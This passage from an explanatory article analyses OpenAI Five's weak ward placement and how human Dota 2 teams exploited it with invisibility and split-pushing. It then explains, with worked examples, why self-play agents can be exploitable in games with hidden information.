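The signal therefore has to come from the value prediction, *V*. If the network has learned that a ward on a certain cliff improves the team's prospects, *V* rises as soon as the ward is placed, and the agent gets credit immediately. Otherwise, a good ward gets no more credit than a useless one. The network has to learn the ward's value by working backward through five or six segments. It first learns that seeing an ambush coming is better than walking into one, then that having the ward in place half a minute earlier is better than not having it, and so on.

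The signal is also small. Suppose one good ward in five prevents a death three minutes later. Counting only the penalty for the death, the ward is worth 0.2 × 1 × 0.61 ≈ 0.12 points when the agent places it. Landing the final blow on a creep earns about 0.4 points at once. The ward would be worth more if we also counted the gold and experience that the enemy fails to gain. Even then, the network has to detect the ward's effect among three minutes of fights and falling towers, any of which can change the total by several points.

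There is good evidence that the system could learn from distant rewards in general. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, its win rate rose, up to the longest horizon they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Dębiak also said the agent learned more easily than expected to move heroes between lanes early in the game, even though this lowers reward at first. Delayed reward made warding harder to learn, but it does not explain why the agent failed at warding when it learned to move heroes around the map.

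### Was warding too rare to learn?

Berner and colleagues call placing observer wards a "rare action". They explain the risk to learning such actions most clearly for teleporting, another rare action that received its own output. If teleporting had shared an output with the spells that heroes use constantly in fights, the training signal from those spells would have drowned out the signal from teleporting.

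As a rough estimate, if OpenAI Five placed as many wards as professionals did, only one in about 5,900 of its decisions was to place a ward. The professional matches that Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues studied contained about 34 wards each, or 17 per team, and OpenAI Five's five heroes make about 100,000 decisions between them in a 45-minute game.

That is a tiny share, but the system trained on so much data that it still had many examples to learn from, although each one carried a weak signal. At its largest scale, each update of the network used almost 3 million time steps with five heroes each, which by the same estimate includes about 2,500 ward placements.

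Rarity probably did more harm by limiting what the agent tried. To discover a good ward position far from the fighting, a hero has to leave the creeps that provide gold, walk to the right cliff and place the ward there, and the benefit has to occur often enough for the agent to notice it. A policy that makes small random changes to its actions will seldom complete this sequence. Berner and colleagues describe a related danger, that an agent given a new action may quickly learn never to use it and so never find the few situations in which it helps. The agent went on using wards because the script kept delivering them, but it could settle into dropping them wherever it happened to be.

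### Bugs and a possible decline

Most of these explanations would account for an agent that was always bad at warding, but Dębiak remembers that this one had once been much better. The developers made only minor changes to the reward over the whole project, and warding was already rare and slow to bring any benefit in August 2018. If the agent's warding got worse after that, something else must have changed.

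At the match on 5 August, each hero had its own courier, which enemies could not kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers constantly brought healing items. From 18 August the whole team shared one courier, which changed when items arrived and could have changed how often a hero's item slots were full. A game update in December 2018 added an item slot and altered the map, so some positions that the agent had learned to ward may have lost their value.

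Surgery could also have damaged the agent's warding without anyone noticing. Zhang wrote that surgery had often "failed silently", leaving the agent behaving strangely after a restart. The developers also suspected that their work on moving items between slots had disrupted learning. The agent could still win despite such faults. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the version that beat amateur teams had serious bugs, including one that gave the agent a large penalty for reaching level 25.

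But the evidence for a decline is weak. Dębiak compared the two versions from memory, and PC Gamer described awkward wards in the same match that Dębiak remembered as better. Nobody seems to have measured the difference, although a score like the one Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues developed could have been applied to the replays. The overall results would not have revealed a decline in warding either, because the agent as a whole became far stronger. According to OpenAI, the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had played at The International in August 2018.

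### Opponents with the same weakness

The agent learned what wards were worth by playing against itself. If its copies rarely set up the ambushes that a good ward would reveal, warding well brings little benefit in training, even if it would help a lot against people. Dębiak described a similar error, writing that playing only against itself led the agent to greatly underestimate how well an attack with all five heroes would work against human players.

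OpenAI Five did ambush its opponents. In June 2018, OpenAI listed successful ambushes among the agent's strengths, although Synced saw too few of them in the loss to paiN. The agent also needed less warning than a human team because it reacted to surprise attacks immediately and coordinated well in fights. Poor vision may have done so little harm when the agent played copies of itself that training barely rewarded better vision.

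No published experiment separates these causes. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many details of the system, including some large ones, without full ablations (tests that remove or change one part at a time). Their published experiments varied factors such as the amount of data, the horizon and the number of heroes, and measured overall skill rather than where the agent placed its wards.

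Berner and colleagues do not describe how the second agent placed its wards, which could have helped narrow down the cause. OpenAI trained that agent without surgery but kept the scripted purchases, the same kind of reward and self-play. Damage from surgery would be an unlikely cause if the second agent also dropped its wards in piles. If it placed them well, the reward and self-play could not by themselves explain OpenAI Five's bad placement.

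## How did human players use hidden information against OpenAI Five, and how often did it work?

From 2018 on, human players tried to beat OpenAI's bots with invisibility, ambushes and the fog of war. These methods saved heroes and won some kills, but reports link them to only a small share of the bots' defeats. The clearest success came in the Arena, where one team won ten games in a row using invisibility as part of a wider plan to attack buildings in different lanes and avoid fights.

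The table shows the results of the main matches, counted from the bots' side.

| Date | Opponents | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 August 2017 | six current and former professionals, one against one | 26–1; an older version 1–2 |
| 5 August 2018 | four former professionals and another strong player | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Big God | 0–1 |
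| before 13 April 2019 | Team Lithium, SG e-sports and Alliance, in private | 6–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 teams in the Arena | 7,215–42 |

### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played a smaller game with one hero on each side. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the then-current version lost only one game to a professional that August, to Pajkatt. Sumail, the top player in this format, lost six games in a row to the newest bot but won two of three against the version from the day before.

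Pajkatt won by buying a magic wand early. The wand gains charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can use them to heal. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added early wand purchases to the bot's training games.

OpenAI then let visitors at The International play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try anything they liked. Three tricks worked:

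- Players repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into chasing them around the map, until the bot's tower fell for lack of support.
- They bought two cheap items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, which gave them an early kill.
- Very skilled players killed the bot at once by landing three to five "razes", a hard-to-aim attack, in quick succession.

The bot failed against these tricks because it had never trained against such play. None of them depended on hiding information from it. In the first, for example, the creeps were on the bot's own side, so it could see where they were.

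In this format the bot made better use of the fog than its opponents did. Sumail noticed that it cast razes from places its opponent could not see. A spell cast out of sight adds no charge to the opponent's wand, a rule OpenAI's developers had not known.

### August 2018: invisible escapes and a change of opponents

OpenAI Five beat teams of OpenAI and Valve employees, amateurs and semi-professionals in June 2018, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Its first major public test came on 5 August. Before that match, MoonMeander, one of the human players, told PC Gamer that nobody could beat the bots on mechanical skill, and that to win, a team would need to surprise them with how it used the fog, its items and its heroes' abilities.

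The human team used hidden information against OpenAI Five a few times. Several times its heroes turned invisible and left a fight, and the bots did little to stop them. In the second game, a human player used Earthshaker's Fissure to cut off one of the bots' heroes, which stood still instead of looking for a way around. OpenAI Five still won the first game in under 22 minutes and the second in under 25, with more than twice as many kills as its opponents.

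The humans won the third game in 36 minutes, but only because the audience had picked a deliberately bad set of heroes for the bots, so the result is not evidence about vision. Before the game, OpenAI's system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%.

The rules also banned illusions, a common way of deceiving opponents in which a hero or item creates false copies of a hero. Merlini, another of the human players, thought this helped the bots because they never had to tell real heroes from copies. The players later learned that OpenAI was instead concerned that the bots would control several units at once better than any human could. OpenAI kept the ban for the OG match and the Arena, so none of the results show how OpenAI Five would have handled illusions.

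Four days later, OpenAI Five lost a private series to Team Secret, which was then ranked fourth among professional teams. In a message reprinted in The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the bots won the first game and lost the next two as Team Secret adjusted to their style. He added that several non-professional teams had beaten the bots the following week, but did not say how they won. The Team Secret series suggests that good players could learn something useful about the bots from one game.

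### The two losses at The International 2018

On 22 August, OpenAI Five played paiN, a Brazilian professional team, and lost after about 51 minutes. The bots got more kills, 45 to 41, and won most of the large fights, but they kept losing towers. The next day they lost in 45 minutes to Big God, a team of well-known Chinese players.

Reports on both games mention the bots' poor vision, but none presents it as the main cause of their defeats. Synced listed bad warding among the bots' mistakes against paiN. In *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity*, gabhernandez (2018) wrote of both matches that the bots "sometimes placed numerous wards at questionable locations" and spent too long in Roshan's pit. The Register also reported that they lingered outside the pit and cast powerful spells that hit few enemies or none.

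Most observers blamed strategy for the bots' losses. OpenAI wrote that the bots lost to "various high-level strategic pushes" by paiN, and TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk’s AI bots in Dota 2* described squandered opportunities. The writer gwern, who hosted a discussion of the games on Reddit, thought Big God had played "the long game". In gwern's view, the bots had the patchy knowledge and unexplained blind spots typical of systems that learn only by playing themselves.

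A commenter in that discussion described a mistake from the Big God match that had little to do with hidden information, because all five human heroes were dead and the fog had no enemy heroes to hide. This was forty minutes in, and the bots could have destroyed the humans' barracks, which would have made the bots' creeps stronger. Only three of their heroes attacked, while a fourth wandered near the top of the map. The whole human team then paid gold to return to life early, which any player can do, and caught the attackers outnumbered under a tower.

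OpenAI said the system needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted parts. It did not blame a late rule change that cut the number of couriers from five to one, though Jonathan Raiman told Synced that the bots might not have fully adapted to it. Nobody at OpenAI publicly named warding as a reason for the defeats, even though the developers knew the bots were weak at it.

### OG picks an invisible hero

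By April 2019, OpenAI had trained the system with eight times as much computing power. OG looked for weaknesses before the match and, according to Win.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, chose its heroes for the first game to exploit two that OpenAI Five seemed to have, against early ambushes and unpredictable play. Topson, one of OG's players, made the unusual choice of playing Riki, a hero who can turn invisible and kill lone opponents, in the middle lane. Another player, Sébastien Debs, cut creep waves, killing enemy creeps before they reached the place where the two sides normally meet.

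The plan worked at first, and the game was close. Once OpenAI Five began seeking out large fights, it won them repeatedly, often with heroes surviving with very little health left.

A reader's comment below Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) explains why Riki, an invisible hero who needs isolated targets, achieved so little. Riki "caused some headaches" early on, but the bots attacked so aggressively and moved together so often that none of their heroes was alone for more than a few seconds. This fits the main article, which describes the bots repeatedly sending extra heroes into a lane to outnumber their opponents.

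OG also had less time to take advantage of a successful ambush. A team that kills a hero normally outnumbers its opponents until that hero returns, but Dotabuff noted that from about level nine, OpenAI Five paid to bring most of its heroes back immediately.

The reader also praised the bots for buying wards and dust, an item that reveals invisible heroes. Scripts controlled what the bots bought, so these purchases are not evidence that the policy had learned to prepare for an invisible opponent.

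OG lost the second game faster than the first, after the bots reached its barracks at 17 minutes. The defeat does not prove that OpenAI Five handled hidden information well, because OG tried the idea only once, with an untested set of heroes, against a team that was better in open fights.

After the match, OG's captain, N0tail, still thought the bots had exploitable flaws in how they played around vision. Irpan (2019) quotes an interview in which he said this and was sure that OG would win at least one game in five. He expected the team to win more often in ten games and to start winning "very very reliably" in 50. N0tail was an expert who had just played against the bots, but he had also just lost to them. OpenAI was about to retire the bots from competition, so OG had little chance to prove the claim.

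### The Arena

The Arena let the public try what N0tail had described. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn to what extent OpenAI Five is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". The event ran for about 78 hours, from the evening of Thursday 18 April to midnight on Sunday 21 April. Anyone could register and play against or alongside the bots, with the same 17 heroes as in the OG match.

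Every team in the Arena played the same frozen copy of the policy. David Farhi, another of the developers, explained in nadipity's question session that OpenAI had exported this copy a few days earlier and did not plan to replace it during the event, and that it did not learn from the Arena games. A player quoted by Packt Hub saw this as the humans' great advantage: "the bots are locked, they are not learning, but we humans are". Packt Hub wrongly replied that the bots were learning all the time. Win.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* pointed out that a team could repeat whatever worked.

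Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and that OpenAI Five lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams. The loss rate is therefore

42 / 7,257 ≈ 0.58%

This figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the bots. Many people left when they were losing, and some left right after the two sides had chosen their heroes. Without the abandoned games, the rate is

42 / (7,257 − 3,140) = 42 / 4,117 ≈ 1.02%

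The humans would probably have lost most of the abandoned games, so the lower figure may be closer to how often they would have won if everyone had played on. But 43% of the games had no natural ending, and the higher figure better describes the rest. GamesBeat reports 4,075 wins for the bots, which matches the games that both sides finished, but it gives a win rate of 99.4%, while the rate for those games was 99.0%.

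The first human victory took 459 games and a little over six hours. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24, according to ONE Esports. If humans had had the same 0.58% chance of winning in every game, a wait that long would have happened about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that people did better later on, perhaps because they had learned from earlier games or because stronger teams had joined.

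Before the Arena, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick the bots could not handle, and that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. The winners turned out to be very skilled. GamesBeat reports that 115 players beat the bots in competitive games, with an average skill rating of 6,500; OpenAI wrote in 2017 that 58% of players were below 3,000. About 63% of the winners held Immortal, the game's highest rank.

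### Why luck cannot explain ten wins in a row

At least 24 of the 29 winning teams beat OpenAI Five exactly once. The 29 teams won 42 games in total, so 13 were repeat wins. One team, with ten victories, had nine of these, and the other 28 teams had only four between them. The teams that won once may have found a real weakness, or they may have been good players who had one very good game after many attempts.

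There were probably fewer than 29 separate groups. Twenty-nine full teams would have 145 places, but only 115 players won. Unless some teams had fewer than five human players, some people must have won with more than one team, and they may have taken their methods from one team to another.

The ten wins are different. If the team had the average chance of winning a completed game, and each game was independent of the others, the probability of winning ten in a row would be

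0.0102¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰

Such a run could have begun at fewer than 4,117 points in the Arena. Even allowing for all of them, the chance of one occurring anywhere in the event is below 10⁻¹⁶.

This comparison is not quite fair, because a strong team has a better chance of winning than the average team. A fairer one uses GamesBeat's figure for teams with at least one victory, which won 24% of their games. That implies they played about 175 games in total. At that rate, the probability of ten straight wins is 0.24¹⁰, or about one in 1.6 million, even though the 24% includes those ten wins.

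A team would need to win about 74% of its games to have even a 5% chance of winning ten particular games in a row. If professional teams won that often with their normal play, the probability of their losing all eight of the games that OpenAI announced in April 2019 would be 0.26⁸, or one in 48,000. So the team that won ten in a row was either far better than four professional teams, including the world champions, or had a method that suited this opponent. The second explanation is much more likely, especially since ONE Esports reports that the team used the same strategy throughout.

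### What the team with ten wins did

ONE Esports describes the strategy as split-pushing. The players each took a lane and attacked buildings there instead of gathering for a fight, and they left when the bots came for them.

This avoided large group battles, which OpenAI Five did best and, according to Berner and colleagues, relied on heavily. A group of five can defend only one place at a time, and a hero needs about 45 seconds to walk from the top lane to the bottom one. Teleporting is faster, but players must wait before they can use it again. If all five bots went to defend the top lane, the bottom lane was undefended.

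The players also cut creep waves to protect their own base. Dota 2's buildings have "backdoor protection", which makes them much harder to destroy while no enemy creeps are nearby. The human team kept this protection active by killing the bots' creeps far from the base. The bots' heroes could still reach the buildings but could not destroy them quickly.

Invisibility made the plan safer. The players used it to escape when several bots closed in, and to reach a building, damage it and disappear again. ONE Esports says the AI "had yet to properly figure out" invisibility. The bots were also slow to defend their ancient. The players bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the bots reacted.

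OG used an invisible hero and cut creep waves five days before the Arena opened, but lost. The Arena team probably did better because it refused the large fights that OG still took. It could also play against the same policy many times and correct its mistakes, whereas OG had only two games on stage. ONE Esports does not say which heroes the Arena team chose or how many games it lost before it found its method, so it is hard to tell how much each part of the plan contributed.

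Only some of the method depended on hidden information. The game hid an invisible hero's position from bots without true sight. But the bots could see which opponents were able to turn invisible, and the humans' repeated escapes suggest that the policy used this information poorly. The item script may also have contributed, since a hero with no dust or sentry wards cannot reveal anyone, however good its policy is.

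The agent failed to defend its ancient even though its observations included the health of its own buildings, so it had the information but used it badly. The same applies to a tower under attack in an empty lane. The fog mattered more between attacks, when a human hero walked out of sight and could reappear in any of several places. Observer wards on those routes would have given the bots a few seconds to prepare, so their bad warding probably made split-pushing easier. Warding cannot have been the whole problem, since the bots also failed to respond well to attacks in full view.

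### Other tactics, reported and imagined

ONE Esports mentions Reddit threads and Discord servers where players collected ideas for exploiting OpenAI Five. Many were guesses, and some could not have worked. The table separates tactics used in a reported game from those that players only proposed.

| Tactic | Kind of blind spot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping while invisible | hidden by the rules, with a poor response to visible clues | 5 August 2018; ten wins in the Arena |
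| Attacking buildings in separate lanes | mostly seen but badly modelled | ten wins in the Arena |
| Cutting creep waves | probably seen but badly modelled | ten wins in the Arena; OG tried it and lost |
| Rushing an exposed ancient | seen but badly modelled | ten wins in the Arena |
| Trapping a hero with Fissure | unclear | one clear case on 5 August 2018 |
| Ambushing lone heroes with Riki | hidden by the rules | OG tried it and lost |
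| Ambushing from the fog or under smoke | hidden by the rules | a viewer's impression of games that humans won |
| Using Shrapnel to hurt heroes who walk into it | unclear | players noticed the weakness, but no report links it to a win |
| Filling the agent's list of nearby units | missing from the input | a joke on Reddit |

There is little evidence about ambushes, although they are central to ordinary play. In nadipity's question session, a user called Wivyx, who had watched the games that humans won, wrote that the bots seemed to react only to what they saw. When no enemy was in view, they did not appear to infer that the enemy was probably preparing an attack under smoke. If Wivyx was right, OpenAI Five was poor at inferring what hidden opponents were doing, and an ambush should have worked well against it.

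Susan Zhang replied that it was hard to compare the system's play with human reasoning, and that it had learned to counter the strategies that came up in its training. Zhang cited a moment in the first OG game when the bots predicted a 95% chance of winning, while most of the developers still thought the game was even. The bots won a fight soon afterwards. This shows that OpenAI Five could assess its overall position well, but not that it anticipated enemies it could not see. Wivyx had not named a particular game, so the exchange does not settle the question.

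The idea of crowding the agent's input came from a user's joke in the same session about the agent's limit on the number of units. The user wrote that Nature's Prophet, a hero who can summon many creatures, "basically makes your hero invisible". The trick would not have worked, because the limit never removed enemy heroes and Nature's Prophet was not among the 17 heroes. A team could still have used ordinary creeps to hide other creeps in a distant lane, but no reported game shows anyone doing so.

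Players could more plausibly have exploited the bots' poor handling of Sniper's Shrapnel ability, because Sniper was available in the Arena. They could have used Shrapnel to guard a narrow path or wear the bots down before a fight. Several people in the question session knew about the weakness, and some of the 29 winning teams may well have exploited it.

### How much of this was due to vision?

No published study has sorted the bots' 42 losses by cause, so the share due to vision is unknown. ONE Esports covers ten of them, in which invisibility was one part of a larger plan. The bots could have lost the other 32 to ambushes, better fighting, good hero choices or bad luck. Zhang said the team would watch the defeats for anything unusual, and Raiman promised an analysis of the results along with the replay files. Berner and colleagues' later paper gives the totals but doesn't explain the losses.

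For a study to be useful, researchers would have to check what the bots could see before each important mistake. If a hidden group killed a lone hero, they would need to know whether a human player in the same position could have expected the attack. They would also need to examine the games the bots won, because a tactic that appears in half of the defeats may have failed in hundreds of other games.

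Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together during the Arena to catalogue every weakness, and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with hand-written rules. This gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and "hard to subvert". In a message quoted by ONE Esports, Brockman acknowledged that the scripted parts of the system were a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but listed invisibility among the things the policy could still learn.

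Critics thought the test was too narrow to support that much confidence. In a discussion of the OG match hosted by gwern, one commenter argued that players usually counter early group attacks by split-pushing with very mobile heroes, and that OpenAI's list of 17 left those heroes out. Another noted that professional teams had little reason to practise a reduced version of the game when real tournaments paid prize money. Both points suggest that the Arena results understate what determined opponents could do. The first is less certain, because OpenAI Five would also have trained against the missing heroes if they had been in the game.

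Brockman's narrower claim is well supported. The successful strategy needed five coordinated players who could survive alone against a very strong opponent, and thousands of teams never beat the bots. But OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate came from games against everyone who turned up, most of whom had no working plan, so it is weak evidence of how the system would do against opponents who had found one. Before the Arena, gwern had proposed a stricter test. If players who coordinated their attempts could neither drag the bots into a long game nor trick them, it would be safe to conclude that the system was very good. One team found a way to win repeatedly, and OpenAI closed the Arena before it was clear how many others could copy it.

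## Why can an agent trained against itself be beaten through hidden information?

An agent that trains against itself learns to beat opponents who play as it does, so it may lose to opponents who play differently, such as the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. Game theory has a precise measure of how much an opponent can gain by working out an agent's habits.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

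If each team counts as one player, Dota 2 is roughly a two-player game in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. A strategy may include chance, such as warding a certain cliff in three games out of five. A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

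In a game of this kind, every equilibrium gives the same average result, called the value of the game. A side that plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least that result on average, even if the opponent knows the strategy.

Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against a strategy than it would win against perfect play. Let σ be a defender's strategy, *u*(*a*, σ) an attacker's average payoff from playing *a* against it, and *v*\* the attacker's payoff in equilibrium. In the form that *StratFormer* (2026) uses, exploitability is

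ε(σ) = maxₐ u(a, σ) − v*

Researchers often report the average of the two sides' exploitabilities, which is zero only if the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

### A game with one ward

Suppose a defender has one ward and can place it on route A or route B. An attacker picks a route without knowing where the ward is. If the route is warded, the defender sees the attack coming and the attacker loses 1 point. If it is unwarded, the attacker gains 2 points on route A or 1 point on route B. The table shows the attacker's payoff, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

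| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Ward on A | −1 | 1 |
| Ward on B | 2 | −1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the defender wards A. The attacker's average payoffs are

attack A: −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

attack B: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The attacker will choose the route with the higher payoff, so the defender does best by making the two payoffs equal. This happens when 2 − 3p = 2p − 1, so p = 3/5. Either attack then has a payoff of 0.2.

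The same reasoning gives the attacker's strategy. If the attacker chooses A with probability *q*, the attacker's payoff is 1 − 2*q* when the ward is on A and 3*q* − 1 when it is on B. These are equal at *q* = 2/5, where both are 0.2. In equilibrium, the defender wards A with probability 3/5, the attacker attacks A with probability 2/5, and the value of the game is 0.2 points in the attacker's favor.

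| Defender's strategy | Best response | Attacker's payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A with probability 3/5 | either route | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ward A or B by coin toss | attack A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always ward A | attack B | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always ward B | attack A | 2 | 1.8 |
| Place the ward where it covers neither route | attack A | 2 | 1.8 |

Against an attacker who knows the defender's habits, always warding B is as bad as wasting the ward.

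Suppose the defender trains against a partner that always attacks A. A defender who always wards A wins 1 point in every game, while the equilibrium strategy loses 0.2 points a game on average. Training therefore pushes the defender away from the safe equilibrium strategy and toward one with an exploitability of 0.8. Its training results look excellent, and the flaw appears only when an opponent attacks B.

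A perfect partner would not reveal the flaw either. If the partner attacks A with probability 2/5, always warding A loses 0.2 points a game, the same as the equilibrium strategy. The defender has a reason to stop always warding A only if the partner attacks A less often.

A training partner that rarely attacks can also hide the fact that a ward is useless. Suppose the attacker has a third choice, staying at home, which scores 0. If the partner always stays at home, every ward position gives the defender the same score, so training cannot teach the defender to prefer a good one. The first opponent who attacks A then wins 2 points. The same effect may have hidden OpenAI Five's bad warding during self-play.

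In such a small game, the partner would probably soon stop attacking A, because it is also learning, and if it ever tries B it will gain a point instead of losing one. In Dota 2, the equivalent of trying B might be for five heroes to buy smoke, gather, and cross the map together. They will seldom do this by accident, so the better attack can remain undiscovered for a long time.

### What hidden information changes

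In chess, every position has at least one best move, and a perfect player could announce it in advance without losing anything. But in the ward game, a defender who announces the ward's position loses at least 1 point. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses an even simpler game, matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A second player who can see the first coin knows which side to choose, but one who can't see it has to choose heads and tails equally often.

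Not every game with hidden information requires random play. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, found that the first player in three-by-three Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, can always win without randomizing. Ward placement is much closer to matching pennies, because opponents who can predict a ward's position can destroy it or walk around it.

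Hidden information also makes it harder to judge a position. Suppose the attacker in the ward game is already standing at the start of route A. Attacking is worth 2 − 3p points, where p is the probability that the defender has warded A. That is 0.2 points if the defender wards A 60% of the time and −0.7 if the defender wards it 90% of the time. The attacker sees the same thing in both cases. The value of the position depends on the attacker's belief about the ward, which depends on the defender's strategy.

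OpenAI Five's predictions of future reward depended on its opponents' habits in the same way. If the copies it trained against rarely waited in a stretch of forest it couldn't see, it would learn that walking there was safe. That prediction could be badly wrong against a human team, even if it was accurate in self-play.

Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, ran into this problem when they tried to speed up training by starting some practice games from mid-game positions recorded earlier. In a game without hidden information, this changes only how often the agent practises each position. With hidden information, it can also change how likely each hidden fact is, given what a player sees, and so can change the equilibrium. They demonstrated the effect in a small game they built, and reduced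 it by adding an input that indicated whether a practice game had started from the beginning.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose both sides in the ward game repeatedly switch to their best response. The defender starts by always warding A, so the attacker switches to B. The defender then wards B, the attacker returns to A, and the defender goes back to warding A. Every change improves the result against the current opponent, but after four changes both sides are back where they started.

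Smaller changes do not solve the problem. In terms of the two probabilities, the attacker's average payoff is

u = 3q + 2p − 5pq − 1

The attacker raises this number fastest by changing *q* at a rate of 3 − 5p, and the defender lowers it fastest by changing *p* at a rate of 5q − 2. Let x = p − 3/5 and y = q − 2/5 be the distances from equilibrium. Then

dx/dt = 5y and dy/dt = −5x

These equations describe a circle around the equilibrium. The two strategies never get closer to it, because x² + y² stays the same. A computer must take steps of some size *s*, each of which multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 25s², so the circle slowly becomes an outward spiral. With steps of 0.01, the distance from equilibrium doubles in about 555 steps, unless one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1 first.

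The average of the strategies over a full cycle is the equilibrium. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, points out that this helps little in modern training, where developers keep the last network rather than an average of all the networks so far. Berner and colleagues also used their latest policy. According to *BluffJAX* (2026), self-play makes cycling worse because the agent learns from data it produced itself.

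Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a general account of when self-play works. Let φ(v, w) measure how well agent *v* does against agent *w*. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating *f*, and the difference in ratings determines the result:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its previous version has a higher rating and does better against everyone. In a cyclic game, any agent *v*'s results φ(v, w) average to zero over all opponents *w*, so an agent that improves against some opponents does worse against others. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this form is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

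Self-play relies on the transitive part of a game. It tests whether the new version beats the current one, on the assumption that the new version will then beat all the earlier ones too. In a cyclic game, a long series of such wins can produce no overall improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues name poker and StarCraft among the games in which cycles often arise, because the players have hidden information or move at the same time. In their experiments on two games about dividing limited resources between several contests, self-play did much worse than methods that trained against a population of agents. They chose games with strong cycles, so the size of that gap does not carry over to Dota 2.

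Much of Dota 2 is transitive, meaning that a team that fights and gathers gold better will do better against almost anyone. OpenAI Five's steady gains in skill rating reflect this. Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, which gives each agent a single number; a difference of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. A single number cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rating could have kept rising while the agent became easier to beat in a particular way. Cycles are most likely in warding, ambushes and the choice of where to attack, because the right choice depends on what the opponent expects.

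A cycle is also hard to recognise from inside. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is a bad choice. Similarly, a style of play that loses to the agent's current copies may beat a later version, but self-play will have dropped it by then.

### Why practice against past selves helps only partly

Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play 20% of its training games against earlier versions of itself to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle most opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its latest copy. They cite Balduzzi and colleagues' work on cycles as the reason.

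The first limit on this method is that games against past versions expose the agent only to strategies those versions used. If no earlier version attacked route B, the defender can play any number of games against them without learning that B is open. A human strategy that neither the current agent nor its past versions discovered will not appear in the other 20% of games.

The share of games played against past versions matters too. Suppose the current copy always attacks A, but all the past versions attacked B. The defender then faces an attack on A in 80% of its games. Always warding A gives the attacker 1 − 2(0.8) = −0.6 points a game on average, and always warding B gives the attacker 3(0.8) − 1 = 1.4. Always warding A is still far better for the defender, although it loses a point in every game against a past version. The defender would gain by changing its strategy only if more than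 60% of its opponents attacked B.

This problem is less severe in Dota 2. A match is long and the agent has a memory, so it may notice how an opponent is playing and adapt. Even occasional games against an old strategy could teach it to recognise and counter that strategy. In the ward game, the defender cannot adapt because it is attacked before it has learned anything about the opponent.

OpenAI also did not choose past selves equally often. Each earlier version *i* had a score *qᵢ*, and the system chose it with a probability proportional to e to the power *qᵢ*. Every ten iterations, the current agent joined the pool with the highest score in it. Whenever the current agent beat version *i*, the score changed by the rule

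qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where *N* is the number of past versions and *pᵢ* the probability of choosing this one. A defeat left the score unchanged. Versions that the agent beat easily therefore became rarer in training.

This rule saves computing power, because an agent learns little from opponents that it nearly always beats. But it depends only on who won, not how they played. If a weak early version set up ambushes in an unusual way, that tactic would disappear from training along with the weak play. The effect probably shrank over time, since Berner and colleagues found that the agent faced a wider range of past versions once its progress slowed.

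### Measured exploitability in small games

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly if a game is small enough for a computer to go through every possible course of play. They long relied on very small games, such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision. Rudolph and colleagues wrote faster software that handles games with 6 to 27 million information states.

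Rudolph and colleagues used it to test a common belief that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information, which had led many researchers to build more complicated algorithms. They compared four of these algorithms with three general-purpose methods, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), the method that trained OpenAI Five. All three are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make successful actions more likely.

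The five test games were Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. For every combination of game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 settings three times each, training for 10 million steps per run. They then ran the five best settings another ten times each. This came to 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

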